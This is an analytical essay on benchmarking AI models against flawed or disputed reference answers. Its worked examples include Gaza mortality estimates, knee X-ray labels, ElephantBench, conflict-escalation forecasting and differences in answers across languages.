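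Finally, people may know all the facts and still disagree because they apply different values. In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators must decide whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One always says yes, the other always says no, and no further evidence would settle the matter.

### Deaths in Gaza

Many disputes have several of these causes at once. Gaza's Hamas-run Ministry of Health reported about 49,090 violent deaths between 7 October 2023 and 5 January 2025. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025) describes some critics who thought the ministry's figures were too low because they left out indirect deaths and people missing under rubble, and others who suspected officials of inflating them for political reasons.

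Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025) checked the ministry's count using capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between several lists of deaths to estimate how many deaths none of them recorded. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's count for that period was 39.1% lower. But two of their three lists came from the ministry, and other plausible models of the same lists gave intervals that together ran from 47,457 to 88,332.

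Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, did not use the ministry's lists. Their interviewers visited 2,000 households around the new year of 2025 and asked one person in each to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and say what had happened to them. Of the 9,729 people in the survey, 393 had died violently, which gave an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths for the whole territory (95% confidence interval 63,600 to 86,800). The ministry's figure was 34.7% lower, but women, children and older people made up a similar share of the dead in both counts (54.0% in the ministry's and 56.2% in the survey). Both checks suggest that the ministry counted too few deaths, rather than too many as some had suspected.

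The total also depends on which deaths it includes. Excess deaths from disease and other non-violent causes would add 8,540 to the survey's total. The main estimate treats an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. If all of them had died, the total would reach about 95,900.

Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, then disputed the survey in a letter to the journal that had published it. Eyal (2026) reports in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* that they found one team of interviewers had recorded about a quarter of the survey's violent deaths from a small fraction of its households. Location data suggested to them that interviewers had mostly visited homes along main roads and that several teams had surveyed the same area. They also warned that relatives separated by the war might each have reported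 the same death.

Spagat and colleagues had already recalculated the estimate without that team's data. It fell to 64,100, but the lower end of its interval, 54,100, was still above the ministry's count. They attribute the team's high numbers to its work in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. But leaving out one team doesn't address the complaint about main roads, because that problem could affect the whole sample.

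Their defence against double counting is also incomplete. They trained interviewers to exclude relatives from other households, and point out that the average household in the survey had 4.9 members, fewer than the 5.5 in the general population. But if 100 of the 393 dead had belonged to other households, including them would have raised the average by only 0.05. Other faults probably made the estimate too low. The interviewers couldn't reach people still living in northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, or count households in which everyone had died.

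In the newspaper article *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll*, Zlochin (2026) objected that people had treated the survey's estimate as settled and applied it to deaths the survey didn't measure. Evaluators can heed this warning whatever they think of the survey. The estimate stops in January 2025, so it can't serve as the reference for a later date. It also doesn't contradict the capture–recapture estimate of 64,260, because that estimate covers six fewer months.

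An evaluator could use 49,090 as the answer to "How many violent deaths had the ministry reported?" and a range based on the independent estimates for "How many people had died violently?" A model that answers 50,000 to both questions would then be right on the first and probably too low on the second.

### Knee X-rays scored against two keys

Experts with no stake in the answer can disagree just as much. Baltay and colleagues show how such disagreement can affect a result. In their knee X-ray experiment, described earlier as a possible case of shared error, they scored the same decisions against two sets of expert labels.

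Baltay and colleagues recruited 68 high-school students, 51 of whom judged the 50 knees both with and without the AI classifier's advice, in sessions at least 28 days apart. About half had the advice in the first session and the rest in the second. In the session with advice, students first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's answer, its stated certainty and a heat map of the parts of the image behind its answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier matched 35 of the 50 public labels, with eight missed cases and seven false alarms.

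Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. In this experiment, 0 counted as healthy, 1 as indeterminate and 2 or more as diseased. Baltay and colleagues chose only images with public labels of 0 or at least 2, but their own panel of a radiologist and two trainees graded 23 of them as 1. The table shows how the apparent benefit of the advice depends on which labels are used and which images are included. An odds ratio above 1 means that the advice raised the odds of a correct answer, and a *p*-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

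| Labels used for scoring | Images | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Public labels, images the panel could classify | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Public labels, images the panel found indeterminate | 23 | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Panel, indeterminate images left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, indeterminate images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, indeterminate images counted as diseased | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

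The advice clearly helped when answers were scored with the public labels, but the benefit was no longer significant with the panel's labels, however Baltay and colleagues treated the indeterminate images. Even with the public labels, the benefit wasn't significant on the 27 images the panel could classify. Most of the apparent gain came from the 23 it couldn't. On those images, according to the public labels, the advice turned 116 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones.

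The advice may still have helped a little. Two secondary tests using the panel's labels showed a statistically significant benefit on the 27 images. One compared each student's scores with and without advice (*p* = 0.037). The other compared answers before and after students saw the advice (*p* = 0.046). After seeing it, students corrected 61 wrong answers and changed 40 correct answers to wrong ones.

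The panel's labels cannot simply be treated as corrections to the public ones. Before the three readers conferred, their agreement had a kappa of 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on healthy versus diseased, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their grades were also higher on average than the public ones, so the readers may have been stricter rather than more accurate. Because they settled disagreements by discussion, some images with identical initial ratings ended up with different grades. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that the benefit depends on the choice of labels, without declaring either set right.

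They also looked for signs that the classifier had learned the public labels' mistakes. It matched the public label on 18 of the 22 images where the panel agreed with that label, but on only 17 of the 28 where the panel disagreed. This weakens the case that the classifier and the public labels share errors on these images.

The apparent link between students' personalities and their accuracy also depended on the answer key. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the public labels, but slightly more accurate, though not significantly so, when scored against the panel's. Baltay and colleagues treat this as a warning about small studies rather than a finding about extraverts.

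### Testing whether one shared truth fits

When annotators disagree, the evaluator would like to know whether some of them are wrong or whether the question has more than one good answer. Chew and colleagues start by assuming a single truth and model an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as a sum:

tendency = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

*μ*ⱼ is the truth about item *j*. The other terms are the three sources of error described earlier: the item (*β*ⱼ), the habits of annotator *i* (*ρ*ᵢ), and passing noise on occasion *t* (*σ*ᵢⱼₜ). A curve turns the sum into a probability. To allow for several truths, they add a term for each annotator's own stable reading of each item.

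They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Whether error rates vary more across items or across annotators depends on how errors are defined. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more across items than across annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, error rates varied greatly across annotators (1.19) and hardly at all across items (0.05). Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, though this is partly circular because Chew and colleagues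 used the annotations to identify ambiguity. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own answers on those items.

The test for a single truth uses the second round of judgements:

ln(odds that judge *k* accepts labeller *i*'s answer to item *j*) = constant + itemⱼ + labellerᵢ + judgeₖ + pairᵢₖ

If each item has one true answer, most of the variation should come from the items, because some items confuse everyone. If the true answer differs from person to person, more of the variation should come from the labellers and from particular pairs of labellers, because some people will consistently accept each other's reasoning.

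| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Items | 0.94 |
| Judges | 1.16 |
| Labellers | 0.02 |
| Pairs of labeller and judge | 0.23 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe this task better than one. Their figures only partly support this. The variation between judges may reflect some being stricter than others, which is compatible with a single truth. The variation between pairs is more direct evidence, but it is only a quarter as large as the variation between items, and in four of the 16 pairs annotators judged their own answers. All of the evidence comes from four people doing one task. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

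The test can still help the evaluator decide what to do next. If items account for most of the disagreement, the evaluator should rewrite the ambiguous ones or improve the instructions. If differences between annotators do, it is better to record how many chose each answer than to keep only the majority's choice. With any key that has several annotators per item, the evaluator can roughly separate the effects of items and people, but separating out momentary causes requires asking the same people the same questions again.

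### Why an expert can look like a coin toss

A test with disputed answers may also fail to distinguish a good system from a bad one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* explains this with a model. Suppose the reference is the answer most experts chose, and each expert has a probability *p* of choosing it. A new expert with similar training then has an expected accuracy of *p* on *N* items, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

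If three in five experts support each reference answer, a new expert will score 60% on average, only ten points better than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions. The expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80 on a 100-question test. If nine in ten experts support each answer, that chance is 99%.

Real radiologists' results come close to these predictions. In a collection of 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists provided the reference answers and three others were scored against them. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had agreed and 63% where they had split three to two. AI models followed a different pattern. For spotting medical devices, the radiologists' F1 score fell from 0.98 on the agreed images to 0.72 on the most disputed ones, where four AI models averaged about 0.76. Two of those models were more than 22 points behind the radiologists on the agreed images,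 so an average over all the images would have hidden a large weakness.

The paper therefore recommends reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement. This makes the comparison fairer, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that the reference answer is right, and a good score on clear images isn't evidence of skill on borderline ones. Under the model, an adjudicator's ruling is also one more opinion, which another adjudicator might reverse. Evaluators who use a third person to settle disagreements should keep the original votes.

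### Ways to score a disputed item

The evaluator has five main options, and the right one depends on the cause of the dispute.

| Option | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition in the question | People are counting different things | The question may become easier than the one that matters |
| Score under each key and report all | Two keys are both defensible | Readers may quote only the score they like |
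| Accept several answers | The evidence supports them about equally | Almost any answer may pass |
| Drop the item | No answer is defensible | The test loses its hardest cases |
| Score whether the system reports the dispute | Users need to know about it | False balance |

ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions on which published sources conflict, shows how often a better question would resolve the dispute. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built it by having AI models search little-used web pages for contradictions. They kept a question only if a further web search found good sources for both answers and human reviewers approved it. For the number of people who died in the Columbine school shooting, the benchmark accepts both 13 and 15, which includes the two gunmen. It also accepts two birth dates for Leo Tolstoy, which are the same day in the old Russian calendar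 and the modern one. In both cases, a few more words in the question would remove the conflict.

Scoring under each key is the best choice when no wording can do this, as with the knees. The evaluator should choose the keys before seeing any results and publish every score. If one system beats another under every key, the dispute doesn't affect which one ranks higher.

Dropping disputed items can change a test more than it seems to. When Baltay and colleagues left out the 23 indeterminate knees, 21 of the remaining 27 were diseased. Someone who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%, almost the same as the students' 78.4% without advice. An evaluator who drops items should report how many of the dropped items came from each group being compared, and how a trivial strategy, such as giving every item the same answer, would score on the rest.

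If the evaluator accepts several answers, requiring a system to give all of them rather than just one can greatly change its score. Pan and colleagues call a response complete if it contains every accepted answer and no wrong one, partial if it contains only some of them, and failed if it contains none or includes a wrong one. Of the 32 models they tested, Kimi-K3 had the most complete responses, at 52.4%. Another 45.3% of its responses were partial and 2.4% failed. If one accepted answer had been enough, it would have scored about 98%.

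This scoring rule also needs a complete list of acceptable answers. ElephantBench has several nearly identical questions about how many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic. The accepted answers are 20 million and 50 million for one version, and 30 to 40 million and 50 million for another. A model that answers "20 million or 50 million" to both would be scored as complete on the first and, by the rule as written, fail the second. For numbers like these, a credible range works better than a list.

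### False balance and manufactured doubt

Rewarding a system for reporting disputes can also reward it for repeating falsehoods. The public dataset for *Blind Men and the Elephant* includes a question about where Barack Obama was born and accepts both Honolulu and Mombasa as answers. Obama was born in Honolulu, but political opponents spread a false story that he was born in Kenya, which in effect changed the answer key. A model that answers "Honolulu" gets a partial score, while one that presents both cities as possible gets full marks.

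Another benchmark treats this kind of balance as a fault. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and wrote a factual account and a revisionist one for each. For example, an explosion at a Soviet nuclear site in 1957 contaminated villages in the Urals, while officials kept silent or called it a small industrial accident. Three AI judges first decided whether a model's response was closer to the factual account. They then graded the responses that weren't closer to it on a scale from 1 (presents the revisionist account as true) to 4 (mostly factual). A response that treated both accounts as equally valid got a 3.

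With neutral prompts, 10.6–31.6% of responses from five small and mid-sized models were not close enough to the factual account. Few of these responses endorsed the false, revisionist version outright. More often they left out or softened the worst facts, or gave both versions equal weight. When prompts asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to 80.7–96.9%.

This approach has the opposite weakness, because someone has to decide which account is factual. Ortu and colleagues decided without historians, using mostly English-language or Western sources, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the accounts. An evaluator with strong views could use the same method to label inconvenient scholarship "revisionist". The judges can also penalise a model for following instructions. Some prompts ask for arguments for a debate, and a model that gives both sides without choosing between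 them gets a 3.

Both benchmarks are right to care about disputes, but mentioning an account and giving it the right weight are different skills, and an evaluator should score both. On Obama's birthplace, "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, despite false claims about Kenya" should both get full marks, and "Reports differ" should get none. On violent deaths in Gaza up to January 2025, a good answer would give the ministry's count, add that independent estimates are considerably higher, and perhaps mention the criticism of the survey. An answer that only called the number disputed would leave out most of what researchers have learned.

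To decide which accounts belong in the answer key, the evaluator can set aside unsupported claims by anyone with an interest in the answer and see what evidence remains. No evidence remains in the Kenya story. The Gaza household survey remains, and so does the criticism of its sampling, because anyone can check that criticism against the public data, whatever the critics' motives. The criticism is a reason to widen the range around 75,200, but it isn't evidence that the ministry inflated its count.

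Counting how many sources repeat a claim is a poor substitute for this test. Pan and colleagues found that models were more likely to recall both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. A government that floods the web with its own version could therefore make models more likely to repeat it, and their answers would count as correct under a key built from the same web pages. The evaluator should trace each account back to an original observation and count ten articles based on one press release as one source.

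Excluding sources with an interest in the answer is too strict a rule for places that no independent observer can reach. If survivors report 300 deaths in a village and the army denies that anyone died, the rule would exclude both accounts and remove the reported massacre from the answer key. It is better to keep the item and ask who reported what. A system can then earn credit for correct attribution, but the evaluator should report these scores separately because they don't measure whether the system knows how many people died.

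## Testing whether a model does worse where the reference is also worse

After choosing a scoring rule and dealing with disputes, an evaluator can test whether the model does worse on some kinds of cases, such as wars that few journalists reach or younger patients. The usual test compares the model's errors across cases that differ in the factor under study. But if the reference also gets worse along that factor, the comparison mixes the model's errors with the reference's and can even get the direction of the pattern wrong.

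### How reference error changes the measured effect

Let *m* be the natural logarithm of the model's answer, *r* that of the reference answer and *t* that of the truth. The evaluator wants to know the model's true error, *m* − *t*, but can only calculate *m* − *r*. Adding and subtracting *t* shows how the two differ:

*m* − *r* = (*m* − *t*) − (*r* − *t*)

The measured error is the model's true error minus the reference error. Because this holds for every war, it also holds for the average over any group of wars and for the difference between two groups:

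measured effect = true effect − reference effect

Here an effect is the average error in well-covered wars minus the average error in thinly covered ones. If coverage is measured as a number instead of divided into two groups, the same equation holds for the slopes of straight lines fitted to the errors against coverage.

In the earlier example, 10,000 people died in each group of wars. The reference gave 9,500 deaths for the first group and 5,000 for the second, and the model answered 9,000 and 6,000.

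| | Well-covered wars | Thinly covered wars | Effect of better coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's true error | −0.105 | −0.511 | 0.405 |
| Reference error | −0.051 | −0.693 | 0.642 |
| Measured error | −0.054 | 0.182 | −0.236 |

Better coverage raises the model's answers, relative to the truth, by a factor of 1.5 (0.405 in logarithms), and the reference answers by a factor of 1.9 (0.642). The evaluator therefore measures the difference, −0.236, and concludes that better coverage lowers the model's answers. The sign flips whenever a variable shifts the reference in the same direction as the model, but by more. If it shifted both equally, the evaluator would find no effect.

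Collecting more cases makes the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the measured errors within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 events per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.375 to −0.098. With 10,000 per group, it runs from −0.250 to −0.223. The true value, 0.405, is far outside both intervals.

The equation applies only to signed errors. An evaluator who compares the sizes of the errors would get 0.054 and 0.182 here, and would correctly conclude that the model does worse on thinly covered wars, but would greatly underestimate how much worse. Even that conclusion is partly luck, because if the model had answered 5,000 for the thinly covered wars, its measured error there would have been zero.

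Reference error can also exaggerate a performance gap between groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) studies a model that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans. Each scan had one reference outline by experts and another by an automatic program. The model's score, from 0 to 1, measures how much its outline overlaps with the reference. Against the experts' outlines, the model averaged 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group, a gap of 0.040. Against the automatic outlines, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger, because the automatic program was less accurate for the younger patients.

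This model had learned from the experts' outlines, so it was unlikely to share the program's mistakes. When Parikh and colleagues trained another model on the automatic outlines, the gap measured against the experts' outlines grew to 0.066. Scoring that model against the automatic outlines could have hidden part of the gap, since the model had learned from them.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this by deliberately damaging one group's labels. Enlarging the labelled outlines produced a measured gap of 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7, while shrinking them made the measured gap too small. On celebrity photographs, when the damage was raised from 50% to 75%, the measured gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. An evaluator would have reported an improvement even though the model was getting much less fair.

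### Random errors in the reference

Reference error is much less harmful if it is random and unrelated to the factor. The reference effect is then zero, and the measured effect is right on average. As Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, such error only makes the estimate less precise. If the standard deviation is 0.4 for the model's true errors and 0.3 for the reference's random errors, it is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 for the measured errors. The evaluator then needs (0.5 ÷ 0.4)² = 1.56 times as many cases to get the same margin of error as a perfect reference would give.

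Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because random mistakes in the answer key shrink the gap between groups. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions about well-covered wars and 70% of questions about thinly covered ones. If the key is wrong on 10% of both, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model scores 82% and 66%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

Random error in the reference also misleads an evaluator who compares the sizes of the model's errors across groups, if the reference is noisier in one group. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 everywhere, while the reference's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in well-covered wars and 0.6 in thinly covered ones. The measured errors will have standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.72, so the model will look much less reliable on thinly covered wars, although it is equally reliable on both.

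Errors can also depend on the true value. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) compared workers' survey answers with their employer's payroll records. High earners tended to understate their pay relative to low earners, so estimates of how other factors affect pay could be 10% to 17% too small. War records may have the opposite pattern, since UCDP's coders believe they miss a smaller share of deaths in large events. If well-covered wars also have larger events, event size alone will create a reference effect.

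### Random errors in the factor

Coverage is hard to measure too, and a count of news articles is only a rough guide to what a model has read. If the measured factor equals the true factor plus a random error, the slope shrinks towards zero:

measured slope = true slope × *λ*, where *λ* = *σ*ₓ² / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵤ²)

Here *σ*ₓ² is the variance of the true factor across cases and *σ*ᵤ² is the variance of the error in measuring it. In a course on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) illustrate this with 50 simulated points, where the true slope and both variances are 1, so the expected slope is 0.5. If the true slope is zero, the expected slope is also zero, so this kind of noise doesn't create a false effect, but it makes real effects easier to miss.

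Putting cases in the wrong group also shrinks the estimated effect. If a fifth of the wars in each group belong in the other, a true effect of 0.405 appears as 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.243. Hausman calls this shrinkage the "Iron Law of Econometrics".

The law assumes that the sorting mistakes are random, but they may not be when an AI system does the sorting. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines AI-made labels for LinkedIn data and finds that the people they wrongly left out of one group were its better-paid members. Those omissions accounted for all the bias in the estimated effect on pay, and a larger sample would not have removed it. Similarly, an AI system asked to identify thinly covered wars might overlook the ones it has the least information about, where its answers are probably also worst.

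Shrinkage is also not guaranteed when the analysis includes other variables. *Random measurement error* shows with examples from heart disease that random error can weaken an effect, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged. The analysis can attribute part of a badly measured variable's effect to another variable. Suppose each unit of coverage raises the model's answers by 0.4, African wars have one unit less coverage on average, and being in Africa has no other effect. If *λ* is 0.5 among wars in the same region, the estimated effect of coverage will be only 0.2. Answers will also appear to be 0.2 lower in Africa at the same level of coverage, which could be mistaken for evidence of regional bias.

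Bound and colleagues give a formula that covers all these cases. If *u* is the error in the factor, *v* is the error in the outcome and *β* is the true slope, then

measured slope − *β* = slope of (*v* − *βu*) on the measured factor

When the factor is exact, *u* is zero and *v* is the reference error with its sign reversed, so the formula reduces to the equation derived earlier. If the same random error enters both the factor and the outcome, *u* and *v* are identical and the measured slope is *λβ* + (1 − *λ*). With *λ* at 0.8, an evaluator would then measure a slope of 0.2 even if the factor had no effect.

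### When the model and the reference learn from the same press

Conflict datasets and the text used to train language models both draw heavily on news reports, so they are likely to share errors.

Suppose press reports overstate or understate each war's death toll, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale. The reference repeats the press's errors in full and adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Three models each add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, but they differ in how much of the press's errors they repeat.

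| Share of the press's errors the model repeats | Spread of its true errors | Spread of its measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The evaluator would rank the three models in reverse order of accuracy. The model that copies the press agrees most with the reference but is the least accurate.

Shared error also biases a test of coverage towards finding no effect. If thin coverage makes the press miss half the deaths, and both the model and the reference repeat the press's figures, the two undercounts cancel in the equation. A measured effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter.

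### Nemkova's test in 22 countries

Many of these problems occur together in Nemkova's test of how well Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o forecast escalation. The test measures coverage as articles per event in ACLED, and this ratio is 224 times as high in Israel as in Myanmar. Nemkova sorted the countries into three groups: seven with at most two articles per event, eleven with two to ten, and four with more than ten.

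ACLED supplies both the reference answers and the denominator of the coverage factor. If ACLED misses events in a country, the country's coverage looks better than it is, and escalations may go unrecorded. This could make better coverage appear to go with fewer escalations. ACLED recorded an escalation in 25% of months in the thinly covered group, 22% in the middle group and 4% in the most covered group, which fits that pattern. But missing events probably explain little of it, because two of the four most covered countries are Belarus and Poland, which had almost no armed conflict to record.

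Articles per event is also a doubtful measure of how much text about a country a model was trained on. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but it is in the middle group because it also had the most recorded events. Dividing one imperfect count by another can also add noise. Bound and colleagues found that hourly pay, calculated by dividing yearly pay by yearly hours, was much less reliable than yearly pay.

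Nemkova compares the groups mainly by F1 score, which depends on how common escalations are. A forecaster that always predicts escalation has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of months with an escalation, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

An unskilled rule has an F1 of 0.40 in the thinly covered group, 0.37 in the middle group and 0.08 in the most covered group. Because the same rule scores five times as high in the first group as in the last, comparing F1 across groups can't show where a model is more skilful.

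A better measure for this purpose is the share of escalations a forecaster catches minus the share of other months in which it raises a false alarm. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. The table shows this measure, calculated from Nemkova's published precision and recall on 660 test cases. The logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns a few numbers into a probability, received eleven facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether it was rising, but not the country's name.

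| Forecaster | Thinly covered | Middle | Most covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.39 |

Nemkova reports that logistic regression does about equally well whatever the coverage, since its F1 scores are 0.40, 0.41 and 0.37. The table contradicts this, with scores of 0.11 in the thinly covered group and 0.85 in the most covered group. The 0.11 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the model may be no better than guessing there. The 0.85 rests on only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. Logistic regression caught all five, which is compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 48%, and GPT-4o caught none, which is compatible with a rate as high as 52%.

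This weakens one of Nemkova's main arguments. She reasons that if sparse ACLED records caused the language models to fail in thinly covered countries, logistic regression would fail there too. By this measure, logistic regression nearly does fail there. Escalations may be harder to predict in those countries, or the records may be too poor to show which predictions were right.

The forecasters also had different information. In the main test, the language models received only the country's name and the dates, while logistic regression received recent death counts. The comparison shows that recent deaths help to predict escalation in at least some countries, but not that the models ignored evidence they had. Some of the regression's apparent skill may also come from predicting gaps in the records. If ACLED misses deaths in one fortnight, the baseline is too low, and a return to normal recording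 can look like an escalation.

In another test, Nemkova gave the models ACLED's monthly event counts for the three months before the period that the regression used. Nemkova concludes that the counts made Llama worse in the thinly covered group, where its F1 score fell from 0.40 to 0.34. But Llama got the 0.40 by predicting escalation every time. With the counts, it was slightly better at telling months with escalation from months without, though the improvement could be due to chance. In the middle group, the counts do seem to have made both models worse.

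The models often gave a country the same answer every month, and this finding holds up best because it doesn't depend on the reference answers. Llama predicted escalation every time for the thinly covered countries, but also for Israel, which had the most coverage, and for Ukraine. GPT-4o did the same for Myanmar, Burkina Faso, Haiti, Mali and Sudan, and never predicted escalation in the four most covered countries. These repeated answers fit Nemkova's view that the models were classifying countries instead of forecasting events, but they are much weaker evidence that thin coverage was the reason. *Invisible Conflicts*, a conference abstract about the same study, gives somewhat different figures but describes the same pattern.

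### Asking about the same event in two languages

An evaluator can avoid reference error by comparing two answers about the same event. If the model gives *m*₁ under one condition and *m*₂ under another, the reference drops out:

(*m*₁ − *r*) − (*m*₂ − *r*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂

Studies of discrimination use the same idea. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. This let the researchers measure the effect of the name without knowing who deserved an interview.

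Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, applied this design to war deaths. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from UCDP's data. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

The figures were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (standard error 11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (standard error 12 points). These percentages are relative to the average of the two languages. If that average were 100 deaths, a 34% gap would mean 83 deaths in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic, making the Hebrew figure 29% lower than the Arabic one.

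Steinert and Kazenwadel left out answers that denied the strike or described a different event. This removed 50 answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Several Turkish answers described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, apparently because the model confused the strike with the killing of 13 captives by Kurdish militants in 2021. Counting the excluded answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50%. Reporting them separately is clearer, because an answer that denies an event contains no estimate of its death toll.

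The attacker's language gave lower figures in both conflicts, even though Turkish has far more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. This helps rule out the amount of text available in each language as the only explanation for the gap.

The design shows that language changes the answer, but not which answer is closer to the truth. When Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports, they found that GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages, even though the Hebrew figures were lower. They suggest that the model confused minor strikes with deadlier, better-known ones. The news reports matched UCDP's counts, but this is not independent confirmation, because UCDP also relies on the media. They could not repeat the check for the Turkish strikes, since they found a death count in the Turkish press for only one of the 50.

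GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the questions with GPT-4 for ten strikes from each conflict and found a gap in the same direction, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact figures. The closest test on recent models, Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), covers opinions about the war in Ukraine rather than death tolls. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how far they agreed with 20 statements, half favouring Russia's position and half favouring Ukraine's. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the answers averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian.

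The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but least in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in different languages may have entered the training data. But in languages with little online text, the models may simply understand the statements poorly and give answers near the middle of the scale, which would look like a shift towards Russia.

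Other studies differ on how much language matters. *Same question, different history* (2026) finds that models may credit an invention to different people depending on the language of the question, though models vary widely in this. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score countries' political histories, and translating the prompts for five countries changed the scores only modestly. The models often reasoned in English whatever the prompt's language, so this test may understate the effect of what they learned in other languages.

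### Changing what the model reads

An evaluator can vary how much of a past war's coverage a model sees, even though the total amount of coverage is fixed. For example, the evaluator could give a model 3, 30 or 300 articles about the same war and compare its answers. The differences between the answers don't depend on the reference. If researchers know the war's toll well, the evaluator can also check whether more articles bring the answer closer to the truth.

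The evaluator should remove articles in the order that real coverage tends to lose them, starting with reports from remote villages. Three articles drawn at random from a well-covered war might still give the model a good summary of the whole conflict, which it would rarely get for a war that few journalists reached.

Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* They asked GPT-4 to predict deaths in five countries, with and without a news summary and ACLED's weekly death counts for the previous three months. The extra material reduced GPT-4's average error from 176 to 97 deaths a month in Iran, but increased it from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The reported improvement in Israel, from 218 to 94, may not be real. Every published GPT-4 result for Israel with the extra material is identical to the result for another model, Llama 2,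 without it, so one set is probably a copying error.

Even the result for Iran is hard to interpret, because Nemkova and colleagues also scored the answers against ACLED. A model that sees ACLED's past counts can repeat the database's omissions, so its answers can match ACLED more closely without being more accurate. Supplying only the news articles would reduce this problem, and comparing the two sets of answers directly with each other would not require a reference.

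Researchers can vary the wording of reports in the same way. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tests how models classify reports of violence in West Africa. Adding phrases that condemned one side often changed the classification, even though the facts stayed the same. A difference in scores between two wars could therefore come partly from how journalists write about them, as well as how much they write.

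These experiments measure the effect of text in the prompt, which may differ from the effect of text in training. To study training, researchers can train copies of an open model on different amounts of coverage. Chupilkin cites a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues in which extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media shifted a model's answers. Such tests are expensive, and outsiders can't run them on closed models.

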